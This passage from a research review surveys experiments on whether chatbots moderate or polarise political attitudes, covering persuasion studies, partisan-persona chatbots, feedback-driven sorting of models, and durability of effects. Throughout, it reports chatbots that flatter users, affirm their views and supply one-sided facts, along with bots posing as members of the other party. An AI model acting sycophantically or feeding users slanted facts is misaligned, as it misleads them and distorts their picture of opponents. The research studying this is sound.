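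Walter's chatbot could do this because it had different arguments for each side. For people who wanted less aid, one argument was that the United States had given Ukraine only about 0.35 per cent of a year's GDP. For people who wanted more, one was that the country had already spent about $175 billion. The chatbot selected information according to the user's opinion but used it against that opinion, which is perspective sycophancy in reverse. It brought people closer together without giving them a common picture of the facts, so this was not shared-source convergence. It was also an incomplete form of deliberation, because each person heard mainly the case against their own view.

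### Whether the conversation matters

In August 2025 Walter compared a chatbot with two older ways of persuading people. The 838 participants considered whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year. Some talked to GPT-4o, and some talked to a person who held the opposing view and would earn a dollar for changing the participant's opinion. Others read a list of ten arguments, five for each side. The chatbot and the human persuaders had the same list.

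| Method | Average change in distance from the midpoint | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | −0.14 | 0.016 |
| Paid human | −0.10 | 0.143 |
| Written list | −0.24 | < 0.001 |

The differences between the three methods were not statistically significant. If anything, the list did best, with both kinds of conversation about 0.13 points behind it in a regression that adjusted for people's starting positions and other characteristics. The chatbot made more arguments than the human persuaders, with a median of five per conversation compared with three, but people who heard more arguments from it tended to moderate less. This is only a correlation, and the chatbot may have kept arguing with the people who were hardest to convince.

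This experiment had no comparison group that went without persuasion, so some of the movement may have happened anyway. Walter again excluded people who chose the midpoint, 4. If two people both waver between 4 and 5, the one who happens to answer 4 is excluded and the one who answers 5 takes part. If that participant then answers 4 the second time, the experiment records a fall in extremity. The human persuaders moved 0.12 points towards the midpoint, slightly more than the people they were trying to persuade. Hearing the other side may have influenced them, but random variation in answers could produce the same result.

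Walter's list and the single message in *Just the Facts* both suggest that a chatbot helps mainly by supplying relevant arguments, and that the conversation itself adds little. If so, chatbots could moderate opinions even among people who ask only one question. But they would have to supply the arguments each person lacked, and a user who asks for reasons to support a policy isn't asking for the ones they lack.

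### Arguing for the other side

Debate teachers often have students defend a view they reject, hoping the students will persuade themselves. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested this with 527 Americans. Most argued with GPT-5.1 about a contested issue, such as postal voting or oil drilling. Some defended their own view while the chatbot opposed it, and others argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it. A comparison group of 58 wrote essays for or against their own view without a chatbot.

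Defending one's own view against the chatbot moved people's positions towards the other side by 0.20 standard deviations more than playing devil's advocate did, and narrowed the difference between their opinions of people who agreed and disagreed with them by 0.21 standard deviations more. It also moved positions by 0.43 standard deviations more than defending one's own view in an essay did. Playing devil's advocate against the chatbot had no clear advantage over doing so in an essay.

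Zhu and colleagues think the devil's advocates were discouraged from reconsidering because a knowledgeable chatbot was eloquently defending their real opinion. People who hope to escape an echo chamber by testing their views on a chatbot may therefore gain more from letting it attack those views than from attacking them while the chatbot defends them. About 17 per cent of the devil's advocates failed to argue their assigned side, which probably made the exercise look less effective than it could be.

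Chatbots that disagree with people do not always change their positions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot posed as a supporter of one party, and participants whose chatbot disagreed with them ended up no less extreme than those whose chatbot agreed. Participants had chosen an issue that mattered to them and had at most four exchanges with the chatbot. Hruschka and Appel required at least six messages and told their chatbots to produce counterarguments, which may be why theirs had an effect.

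### Effects on feelings

The chatbot's style affected feelings much more than positions. Hruschka and Appel asked participants how warmly they felt towards someone who disagreed with them on the issue. The listening chatbot raised this rating by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the chat about firefighters, and by 0.55 compared with the blunt chatbot. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have made people colder towards their opponents while making their opinions less extreme, so whether it appears to reduce polarisation depends on which outcome researchers measure.

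Walter's first chatbot changed participants' positions but not their warmth towards people with a very different opinion, the opposite of the pattern in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Participants did say they understood such people better. In the immigration experiment, the chatbot slightly increased people's belief that their opponents shared their moral values, by 2.9 points out of 100. But participants who could share a dollar with an opponent gave away 20 to 25 cents on average, whichever method they had experienced.

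Kim and colleagues varied the chatbot's party and its stance separately, which made four combinations. The baseline was a chatbot that supported the participant's own party and agreed with the participant, because most political conversations are like that. The table shows how the other three combinations differed from the baseline on 100-point scales.

| Chatbot | Affective polarisation | Warmth to own party | Warmth to other party | Perceived issue polarisation |
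|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally who disagrees | −3.1 | −2.3 | no clear change | −4.6 |
| Opponent who agrees | −5.3 | −1.0 | +4.3 | −9.6 |
| Opponent who disagrees | −3.0 | no clear change | +2.3 | no clear change |

In the first row, the thermometer difference fell mainly because participants came to like their own side less. The result in the last row is doubtful because the effect on affective polarisation disappeared when the analysis included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

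The largest effects came from a chatbot that spoke as a member of the other party and told people they were right. Agreement can therefore reduce hostility if it seems to come from an opponent. But this chatbot could also mislead people, because it agreed with whatever they thought. If a Democrat held an opinion that almost no Republican shares, the chatbot would still agree while speaking as a Republican, and the Democrat might leave with a friendlier but less accurate idea of the other side.

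Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, avoided this by telling chatbots to answer as a typical member of the other party, with no scripted positions. They ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans. In one, 679 Democrats spent ten minutes discussing environmental policy with a "Republican" chatbot, debating cats and dogs with a chatbot, or playing the video game Space Invaders. Those who had talked to the "Republican" still rated real Republicans low, at 29 out of 100 on average, but this was higher than the average of 17 in each of the other groups.

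A separate study of 500 people from both parties checked whether such conversations also made people's beliefs more accurate. Participants guessed how a typical opponent would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Democrats greatly underestimated how favourable Republicans were. The "Republican" chatbot's answers were also too unfavourable, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.7 for real Republicans. But the Democrats' initial guesses were even further off, so the conversation made them more accurate. The study had no control group, and people may guess better the second time, but the correction was larger for Democrats, whose initial guesses were less accurate.

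The effect on behaviour was smaller. After 1,069 partisans had talked for five minutes with either an opposing chatbot or the one that debated cats and dogs, they chose whether to spend three minutes talking to a real opponent or contemplating their own death. Sixty-seven per cent of those who had talked to the opposing chatbot chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of the other group. Lira Luttges and colleagues did not report whether participants' policy positions changed, so their results are about feelings, beliefs about opponents and willingness to talk.

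### How long the effects lasted

Hruschka and Appel measured attitudes only immediately after the conversation. The other teams contacted participants again.

| Study | What changed at first | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | A clear reduction |
| Walter, Ukraine | Distance from the midpoint | About a month | A smaller but significant effect |
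| Kim and colleagues | Feelings and perceived polarisation | At least four weeks | Almost nothing |
| Zhu and colleagues | Feelings and positions | Two weeks | No lasting change in feelings |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards Republicans | One week | A tenth to a fifth of the effect |

Changes in beliefs and positions seem to have lasted longer than changes in feelings. One possible reason is that people can still remember a new fact about Ukraine a month later, while unpleasant news stories in the meantime can undo a good impression of the other party. But the studies differed in many other ways, which could also explain this result. Zhu and colleagues changed both positions and feelings, but they asked about a different issue in the second session, so their follow-up can't show whether feelings about the original opponents had returned to their earlier level.

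Walter's follow-up is the best evidence that a change in policy position can last. About 70 per cent of participants returned, and Walter disguised the second survey as an unrelated study under another researcher's name to make them less likely to give the answer they thought he wanted. Those who returned had initially responded to the chatbot much as the full group did. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) notes that the effect had weakened by the follow-up.

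Lira Luttges and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts, using 1,104 Democrats who talked with a chatbot for five minutes. Those who talked to the "Republican" were initially 9.8 points warmer towards Republicans than the control group. A week later the difference was 1.0 point, which chance could explain. In an analysis based on people's rank order, about a fifth of the effect survived. Combining this study with a follow-up of the earlier one gave a small but significant effect of 0.12 standard deviations, mostly among the more extreme partisans.

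### Whether people dislike being challenged

People often liked these chatbots less than ones that agreed with them. Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the moderating chatbot less than the validating one and felt that it addressed their concerns less well, although they said it gave them more new information. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction was highest with an ally who agreed. On a five-point scale, it was 0.8 points lower with an ally who disagreed, 0.7 lower with an opponent who disagreed, and 0.3 lower with an opponent who agreed. Training on users' approval alone is therefore unlikely to produce moderating chatbots.

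A chatbot that listens can reduce the problem. Hruschka and Appel's participants were far more willing to talk again to the listening chatbot than to the blunt one, a difference of 1.35 standard deviations, though both moderated opinions equally well. Participants also enjoyed Walter's immigration chatbot more than a human opponent or a list of arguments. People may prefer a chatbot that challenges them to other ways of hearing the same arguments, even if they find it less pleasant than one that flatters them.

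Lira Luttges and colleagues measured this preference by repeatedly asking 608 partisans to choose between three minutes of talking about immigration with the other side and some number of minutes contemplating their own death. They adjusted the number until both options seemed equally bad. On average, talking to a real opponent seemed as bad as 9.7 minutes of contemplating death, and talking to a chatbot playing an opponent seemed as bad as 5.1 minutes. People would therefore accept the chatbot more readily, but most would still need a reason to talk to it.

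### Choosing what a chatbot aims for

None of these experiments included a chatbot that discussed the same political issue without special instructions. They show that designers can build chatbots that moderate attitudes, but not whether ordinary use does so or how much the instructions added. *Just the Facts* comes closest to testing ordinary use, because its chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when told to inform people instead of persuading them. But those instructions still required counterarguments. An ordinary chatbot might offer counterarguments if a user asked whether the moon landing was fake, but it might not if the user asked for help writing a post in support of lower immigration.

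Designers who want moderation must also decide what counts as moderate. In an earlier version of his paper, Walter called the choice of midpoint debatable and defended it partly by arguing that people tend to favour the status quo. But if the government had doubled aid the month before, "keep the current level of support" would mean twice as much aid, and the same chatbot would argue for that. Hruschka and Appel add that moderation is not always desirable. If one side wants to deny a minority equal rights, a chatbot that draws both sides towards the middle makes those rights a matter for compromise.

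Braver Angels, an American group that brings together people from both parties, already offers its members an AI tool for practising difficult political conversations. Walter suggests that public bodies such as the Library of Congress or Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education could provide something similar, but warns that a hostile government could use the same techniques to drive people apart. A voluntary service would mostly reach people who already want to hear the other side, whereas the participants in these experiments were paid to take part.

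## Experiments that compare agreeing with disagreeing chatbots

If chatbots that challenge people's opinions can moderate them, chatbots that agree with people might make them more extreme. Two research teams have tested both kinds of chatbot on political issues. Their results are consistent for chatbots that disagree with users but seem to conflict for chatbots that agree.

### Experiments in which agreement hardened opinions

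Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with a chatbot. The first used GPT-4o and gun control, with 1,083 Americans in four groups, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*:

- One group talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's perspective.
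- Another talked to a disagreeable chatbot, which had instructions to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.
- A third talked to an uninstructed chatbot.
- A control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

Participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and asking about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

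Iyer reports that, compared with the control group, attitude extremity rose by 2.68 points among people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot and fell by 2.28 points among those who talked to the disagreeable one. Attitude certainty rose by 4.04 points with the sycophantic chatbot and fell with the disagreeable one. If supporters and opponents of gun control each became 2.68 points more extreme, the distance between them would grow by about 5.4 points. The gap between Democrats and Republicans would grow by less, because some Democrats oppose gun control and some Republicans support it.

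The uninstructed chatbot, which is closest to ordinary use, did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. However, the first experiment had about 270 people in each group and could have missed a small effect. If changes in extremity had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 1.7 points. The experiment would then usually miss an effect of 0.9 points, a third of the sycophantic chatbot's effect.

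### One-sided facts and validation

The third experiment tested which part of sycophancy was responsible. It involved 1,183 people and three models, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots each came in two versions, one that gave facts and one that validated or disagreed without giving facts. There was no uninstructed chatbot this time.

When the chatbots provided facts, people who talked to the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, the two groups did not differ. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment. This conclusion is stronger if the difference with facts was significantly larger than the difference without them, because one result can reach significance while a similar one narrowly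 misses it.

Other evidence suggests that the information a chatbot gives matters more than its compliments. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, the chatbot's choice of examples seemed to do more harm than its praise. Conlon and Schwardmann scored their conversations about everyday decisions for flattery, for agreement, and for the share of arguments that supported the user's leaning. The share of supporting arguments best predicted how much people with opposite leanings converged, and flattery predicted it worst. So perspective sycophancy seems to cause most of the polarisation, while agreement sycophancy mainly makes the chatbot pleasant.

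The result also limits how far the older research on agreement between people applies to chatbots. In that research, other people's agreement could make opinions more extreme even when it carried little information, but agreement from a chatbot that provided no facts did not detectably do so.

### Enjoyment, trust and perceived bias

People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This counts against the idea that people discount flattery, at least political flattery, because users who do not notice a slant have no reason to correct for it. These results also suggest that users' impressions are a poor test of political bias.

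Sycophantic chatbots also led participants to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Some of the increase in certainty may therefore have come from a general boost to their self-regard that had little to do with gun control or abortion.

People dislike disagreeable chatbots, but they don't necessarily want as much flattery as possible. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic of the two chatbots again. The difference is tiny and only marginally significant, but it gives companies no reason to add flattery.

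A chatbot may lose little trust by giving balanced responses. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that reinforced people's views, opposed them, or gave a balanced response. Participants trusted the balanced and reinforcing chatbots more than the opposing one. People may dislike only constant opposition. If so, a company could include the other side's best arguments without driving users away.

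Constant opposition may also affect how people talk to one another. In the same study, people expressed more agreement in later conversations after talking to a chatbot that always agreed with them, and less after talking to one that always opposed them. A chatbot that disagrees with someone could therefore moderate their opinions while making them more argumentative.

### An experiment in which agreement had no clear effect

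*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to strengthen the view a participant had stated, to weaken it, or to hold a non-political conversation. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. The researchers found no evidence that GPT-4 could make people more confident.

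Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, appear to describe the same experiment. They report 1,293 adults across both waves, which would be about two thirds of the 1,968. Each person had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, then rated their confidence immediately and again 10 to 21 days later. Confidence fell by about 4 points on average. They conclude, slightly more cautiously, that GPT-4 "more reliably reduced" confidence than strengthened it.

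It is unclear from the two abstracts whether confidence fell even when GPT-4 was trying to strengthen people's views. If it did, simply discussing an issue may make people less sure of their views, perhaps because they discover how little they know, and even a sycophantic chatbot might reduce their certainty. If confidence fell only when GPT-4 challenged people, the experiment shows that confidence is easier to undermine than to build. Sevi and Mekik's comparison between reducing and strengthening confidence fits this second, simpler explanation better.

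A small sample probably does not explain why strengthening failed. If the 1,968 participants were in three equal groups and changes in confidence had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 2.2 points. The experiment would then very probably have detected a rise of 4.04 points, the effect of the sycophantic chatbot on certainty in the other team's experiments, but it could easily have missed a rise of 1 point.

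### Why the results might differ

Both teams found that a chatbot that challenges people makes them less certain. They disagree only about how an agreeing chatbot affects certainty. Their findings on extremity can't be compared because the GPT-4 experiment doesn't report it. The table compares the two designs.

| | Rathje and colleagues | Sevi and Mekik |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing chatbot's instruction | Validate and affirm the user's perspective | Strengthen the user's stated view |
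| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | GPT-4 |
| Outcomes | Extremity and certainty | Confidence |
| Comparison group | Talked about dogs and cats | Had a non-political or neutral conversation |
| Topics | Gun control, abortion, immigration, healthcare | Global affairs, the economy, housing, immigration, social or environmental concerns |

The most promising explanation is that the agreeing chatbots provided different amounts of one-sided information. The effect depends on what the chatbot writes, even if an instruction to strengthen someone's view sounds more forceful than one to validate it. GPT-4 is older than the models in the other experiments, and it may have responded mostly with encouragement and few facts. If so, the experiment on facts and validation suggests it would have had little effect. Researchers could check this by counting the supporting facts in both sets of conversations.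 They could also give each instruction to both GPT-4 and a newer model, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the model. However, GPT-4 argued well enough to lower people's confidence when instructed to, which casts some doubt on this explanation.

The choice of comparison group could also hide an effect. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a non-political conversation for this group, whereas Sevi and Mekik write that the chatbot engaged neutrally with participants' views. Suppose an agreeable conversation raises confidence by 3 points, a neutral conversation about the same issue raises it by 2, and a conversation about pets doesn't change it. The measured effect of agreement is then 3 points if the comparison group talks about pets, but 1 point if it talks neutrally about politics. A neutral conversation could plausibly raise confidence, because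 Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident in their decisions after talking to an ordinary chatbot. An experiment with both kinds of comparison group would show how much the choice matters.

People who are already confident have little room to become more so. If five people have confidence levels of 70, 80, 90, 100 and 100 out of 100, their average is 88. A chatbot that lowers everyone's confidence by 8 points brings the average down to 80. An equally powerful chatbot that pushes confidence up by 8 points raises the average by only 4.8 points, to 92.8, because two people are already at the maximum.

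Such a ceiling would have to limit most participants' ratings to remove the whole effect. That could have happened if the GPT-4 experiment asked people how confident they were in views they had just put into their own words, since people may be surer of those views than of their answers to a standard question about gun control. Researchers could test this by analysing only people whose confidence started below 80, or by asking the same participants both kinds of question.

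The choice of topics is a less convincing explanation, because an agreeable chatbot should strengthen views more easily on a less familiar issue such as housing than on abortion or gun control. Both teams included immigration, so comparing their results on that issue alone would remove most of the difference in topic.

### Two other experiments with agreeing chatbots

Kim and colleagues also compared agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, using GPT-4.1, and found no clear difference in how extreme people's own positions were. The results for gun control and the other three topics would suggest a difference of about 5 points, which is the rise with sycophantic chatbots plus the fall with disagreeable ones.

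A ceiling effect may again be part of the reason. Participants wrote down their view on an issue that mattered to them, approved a summary of it, and rated how much they agreed with the summary. Most people presumably agree strongly with their own opinion, so an agreeing chatbot could hardly raise the rating. This does not explain why a disagreeing chatbot did not lower it. The experiment also had no group that discussed a non-political topic, so it cannot show whether both kinds of chatbot left opinions unchanged or moved them by similar amounts.

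Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to support people's existing beliefs and found no detectable effect. This trial and a related one on persuasion involved 1,711 people in total. The result is weaker evidence against polarisation than it seems, because the analysis averaged belief in true and false statements across participants and so would miss believers and doubters moving apart by equal amounts.

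The same problem affects their measure of political opinion, which averages agreement with progressive and conservative statements. The trial therefore provides reasonable evidence that sycophancy did not make people worse informed overall, but little evidence about whether their views moved further apart. Luettgau and colleagues could test this by analysing the same data by each person's initial beliefs.

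### How sycophantic a chatbot has to be

A chatbot instructed to flatter is a much stronger treatment than a product that leans slightly towards its user. In the Princeton audit, for example, ChatGPT's memory moved political answers only 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Experiments with instructed chatbots can show that sycophancy is able to make views more extreme, but not how much it does so in ordinary use.

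Conlon and Schwardmann found that telling their chatbot to make users feel confident raised the share of arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62 to 77 per cent. They also sent their 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as sycophantic as the chatbot told to build confidence. They found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

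Their results also suggest how one-sided the arguments might have to be to push people apart. Across the 30 decisions, each additional percentage point in the share of arguments supporting a person's leaning was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence. If that relationship holds across the whole range, people with opposite leanings would stop converging when about 81 per cent of the arguments supported them, and a chatbot that gave only supporting arguments would push them apart by about 0.2 standard deviations.

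This is an extrapolation, and few of the decisions were political. But it could explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found that views converged while Rathje and colleagues found that they hardened. An ordinary chatbot mentions enough objections to bring people closer together, while one told to validate people's views may mention hardly any. Researchers could test this on political issues by giving people chatbots whose facts support their views 50, 65, 80 or 100 per cent of the time.

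## What happens beyond a single conversation

In most of these experiments, people had one or a few short conversations with a chatbot the researchers had chosen. Some effects lasted. People whom GPT-4 had challenged were still less confident up to 21 days later, and Walter's participants still held more moderate views on Ukraine after about a month. But outside experiments, people use the same chatbot for months, choose it over its rivals, and share what it writes. Any of these could strengthen or weaken the effect of a single conversation.

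### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

If users and agreeable chatbots reinforce each other, people should become more certain over many conversations. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks and found no sign of growing certainty, although the conversations were not about politics.

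Three groups each talked to a different version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with people's views, the challenging version questioned them, and the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides. A fourth group used no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations each, every time choosing from a list of 16 topics that included ending a friendship, refusing to help someone and neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues picked situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

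People's certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. The GPT-4 experiment on political confidence found a similar pattern. This makes it more plausible that Rathje and colleagues found a rise in certainty partly because their comparison group chatted about pets. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also did not rate themselves further above average than users of the neutral one.

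Users did feel increasingly understood by both chatbots, but the feeling started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic one. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. For users of the sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 0.13. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

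The result for certainty applies only partly to politics. People rated their certainty about whatever they had just discussed, and the topic could change between conversations, for example from a friendship to sleep. The experiment therefore shows that a sycophantic chatbot did not get better at making people certain, but not what happens when somebody returns to the same opinion about immigration 12 times. Ibrahim and colleagues also reset the chat history after each conversation, so the chatbot could not adapt to the user as one with memory could.

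The result for feeling understood probably carries over better, since it did not depend on memory. Someone who feels understood by a chatbot may ask it political questions they would once have asked a friend. They would hear less disagreement as a result only if their friends disagree with them more often than the chatbot does.

### Choosing an agreeable chatbot

In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a brief conversation about a personal problem with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance, while the other 45.4 per cent preferred a chatbot that did not simply agree with them. People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more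 likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

People are also more willing to return to a chatbot that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. In this experiment and a related one with imaginary conflicts, people trusted the sycophantic replies 6 to 9 per cent more and rated their quality 9 to 15 per cent higher.

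The comparison may overstate the appeal of agreement in practice. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore show that people prefer approval to criticism, but not how many would leave a balanced chatbot for a flattering one. They also measured what people intended to do, and people don't always do what they intend.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from a human and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the AI less, but its agreement made them just as sure that they were right. General distrust of AI may therefore offer little protection to someone who uses a chatbot anyway.

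When people choose how they use chatbots, the political effects could differ from those found in experiments. The effects could be larger if the people who seek out agreement are the ones it affects most, or smaller if those people are already too sure of their views to become surer.

### How partisans could sort without flattery

Partisans could also move apart even if no chatbot flatters its users. Suppose one chatbot leans left and another leans right, and each gives all its users the same answers. If Democrats mostly use the first and Republicans the second, they will hear different things, much as readers of two newspapers do. An audit comparing one chatbot's answers to different people would not detect this.

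The size of the effect depends on how strongly people sort. If the left-leaning chatbot moves each of its users 0.3 points to the left on a scale from 0 to 10, and the right-leaning one moves each of its users 0.3 points to the right, then:

change in party gap = 2 × 0.3 × (share of Republicans using the right-leaning chatbot − share of Democrats using it)

| Republicans using the right-leaning chatbot | Democrats using it | Change in party gap |
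|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.12 |
| 80% | 20% | +0.36 |
| 100% | 0% | +0.60 |

This assumes that a chatbot pushes people in the direction of its lean, however far they have already moved. If people instead move towards the chatbot's position, as Burn-Murdoch assumed, sorting could widen the party gap only if the difference between the two shares, multiplied by the distance between the chatbots, were larger than the gap. With a party gap of 4 and shares of 60 and 40 per cent, the chatbots would have to be more than 20 points apart, but the scale is only 10 points long. Sorting would still reduce the convergence that a single shared chatbot would have produced.

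### Who uses which chatbot

Americans do not yet seem to be choosing different chatbots by party to any great extent. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44 per cent of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026 and 24 per cent used Gemini, compared with 8 per cent for Grok and 6 per cent for Claude. An undated survey by the market research firm EMI Research Solutions found that 56 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. A consumer survey deserves limited weight, but this one would have to be badly wrong for there to be a strong partisan divide over ChatGPT.

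Party may also affect whether people use chatbots. Axios (2026) reports a poll in which 44 per cent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats. If more Republicans than Democrats came to rely on chatbots that lean slightly left, the gap in political attitudes between the parties could shrink.

When people choose between several chatbots side by side, partisan preferences appear. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then selected one. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The difference between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later one,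 when accuracy was rewarded. The latter is about the same as the second row of the table, where the party gap grows by 0.12.

About 71 per cent of participants also returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. The figures Törnberg and colleagues use in their simulation imply that about 77 per cent returned among those who saw the systems' real names, and 65 per cent among those who saw neutral labels. Brands therefore seem to add to loyalty, but people also stay with answers they like.

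When the chatbots' politics were easy to guess, sorting was much stronger than in the experiment with real products. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, offered 293 Americans a choice of two fact-checking chatbots. One listed sources such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other listed sources such as Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The share choosing the right-leaning chatbot was therefore 53 percentage points higher among conservatives than among liberals.

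But this sorting did little to separate people's beliefs about the facts. Correct labels from a chatbot raised trust in true headlines by 1.09 points on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by 0.85. In a companion experiment, where 412 people used both chatbots, these effects hardly depended on whether the chatbot shared the user's politics. The main exception was that trust in a true headline favouring the other side rose less when the chatbot also seemed to be on that side.

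The two chatbots could work so similarly because they mostly gave the same verdicts. Each labelled between 80 and 91 per cent of headlines correctly, and He and colleagues had told both to cite independent fact-checkers where possible. People also believed the chatbots' mistakes, and their trust in a true headline fell by about a point when a chatbot called it false. Partisan chatbots that aren't told to cite fact-checkers could therefore lead their users to different beliefs, and policy questions often have no fact-checker to cite.

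### Whether sorting could drive chatbots apart

Sorting might also reinforce itself. Companies train chatbots on their users' reactions, so a chatbot with mostly Republican users could become more appealing to Republicans and attract more of them. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

To test whether a partisan audience can change a model in this way, they trained one copy of a model on simulated ratings from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic, and another copy on simulated ratings from an audience that was 90 per cent Republican. Then they gave both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. They did this five times with each of three models. The two copies chose different answers to 12, 21 or 41 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, and in all 15 pairs the copy with the Democratic audience gave more Democratic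 answers on average.

Some of these differences must be random, because two copies trained on ratings from the same audience would also differ. A further test with a smaller model suggests the random part is modest. Its two copies disagreed on 31.9 per cent of questions when trained on ratings from separate audiences, and on 3.8 per cent when both were trained on ratings from the whole population. Companies can therefore prevent most of the divergence by pooling feedback.

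The intensity of the training matters more. When Törnberg and colleagues trained two of the main models more gently, the copies disagreed on only 3.1 and 3.8 per cent of questions, and this disagreement could be almost entirely random. The simulated raters were also unrealistically uniform, since every Democrat preferred whichever available answer was most popular among Democrats. The experiment shows that a partisan audience can shift a model towards its own views, but it provides little evidence of how fast this happens to real products.

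Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots. The users tended to choose a chatbot close to their own views. Each chatbot moved towards its audience's average position, while a second force, representing a company's efforts to keep it neutral, pulled it back to the centre. Small differences between the chatbots grew under some settings and faded under others. The values derived from the researchers' experiments include both kinds of setting, so the simulation cannot predict whether real chatbots will move apart.

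It also cannot show that people will polarise, because the users' opinions never change. The equations even set a limit on how far the chatbots can go. A chatbot stops moving when the two forces balance:

chatbot's position = audience's average position × η / (η + λ)

Positions are measured from the centre, η is how strongly the chatbot learns from its audience, and λ is how strongly it returns to neutrality. With the main values, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, each chatbot settles 83 per cent of the way from the centre to its audience's average, so it is still more moderate than its average user. If people move towards a chatbot's position, the spiral would make each audience slightly more moderate. It would polarise them only if a chatbot pushes people further in the direction it leans.

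Sycophancy could slow the spiral, because a chatbot that tells both parties what they want to hear gives neither a reason to leave. Törnberg and colleagues also trained models on ratings labelled with the user's party. One of them, Mistral, then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions, although its copies had differed less than any other model's when they had separate audiences. The researchers ran this test only once per model, but it suggests that companies could make chatbots more alike while making one chatbot's answers vary more between users.

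### Chatbot text in public debate

People who never use a chatbot may still read text that one helped write. The most ambitious attempt to measure the effect of this is Wang and colleagues' study of 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier.

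Their slant scores run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on the phrases each party favours in Congress. "Gun violence" counts as liberal and "voter ID" as conservative. They then classed commenters as liberal- or conservative-leaning by the average score of their comments from June to November 2021.

Nobody knows which comments ChatGPT helped to write, so Wang and colleagues inferred this from style. They looked for longer comments, more passive verbs, and wording that an older language model could easily predict. They also used an OpenAI detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote a text, and treated the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of comments as AI-assisted.

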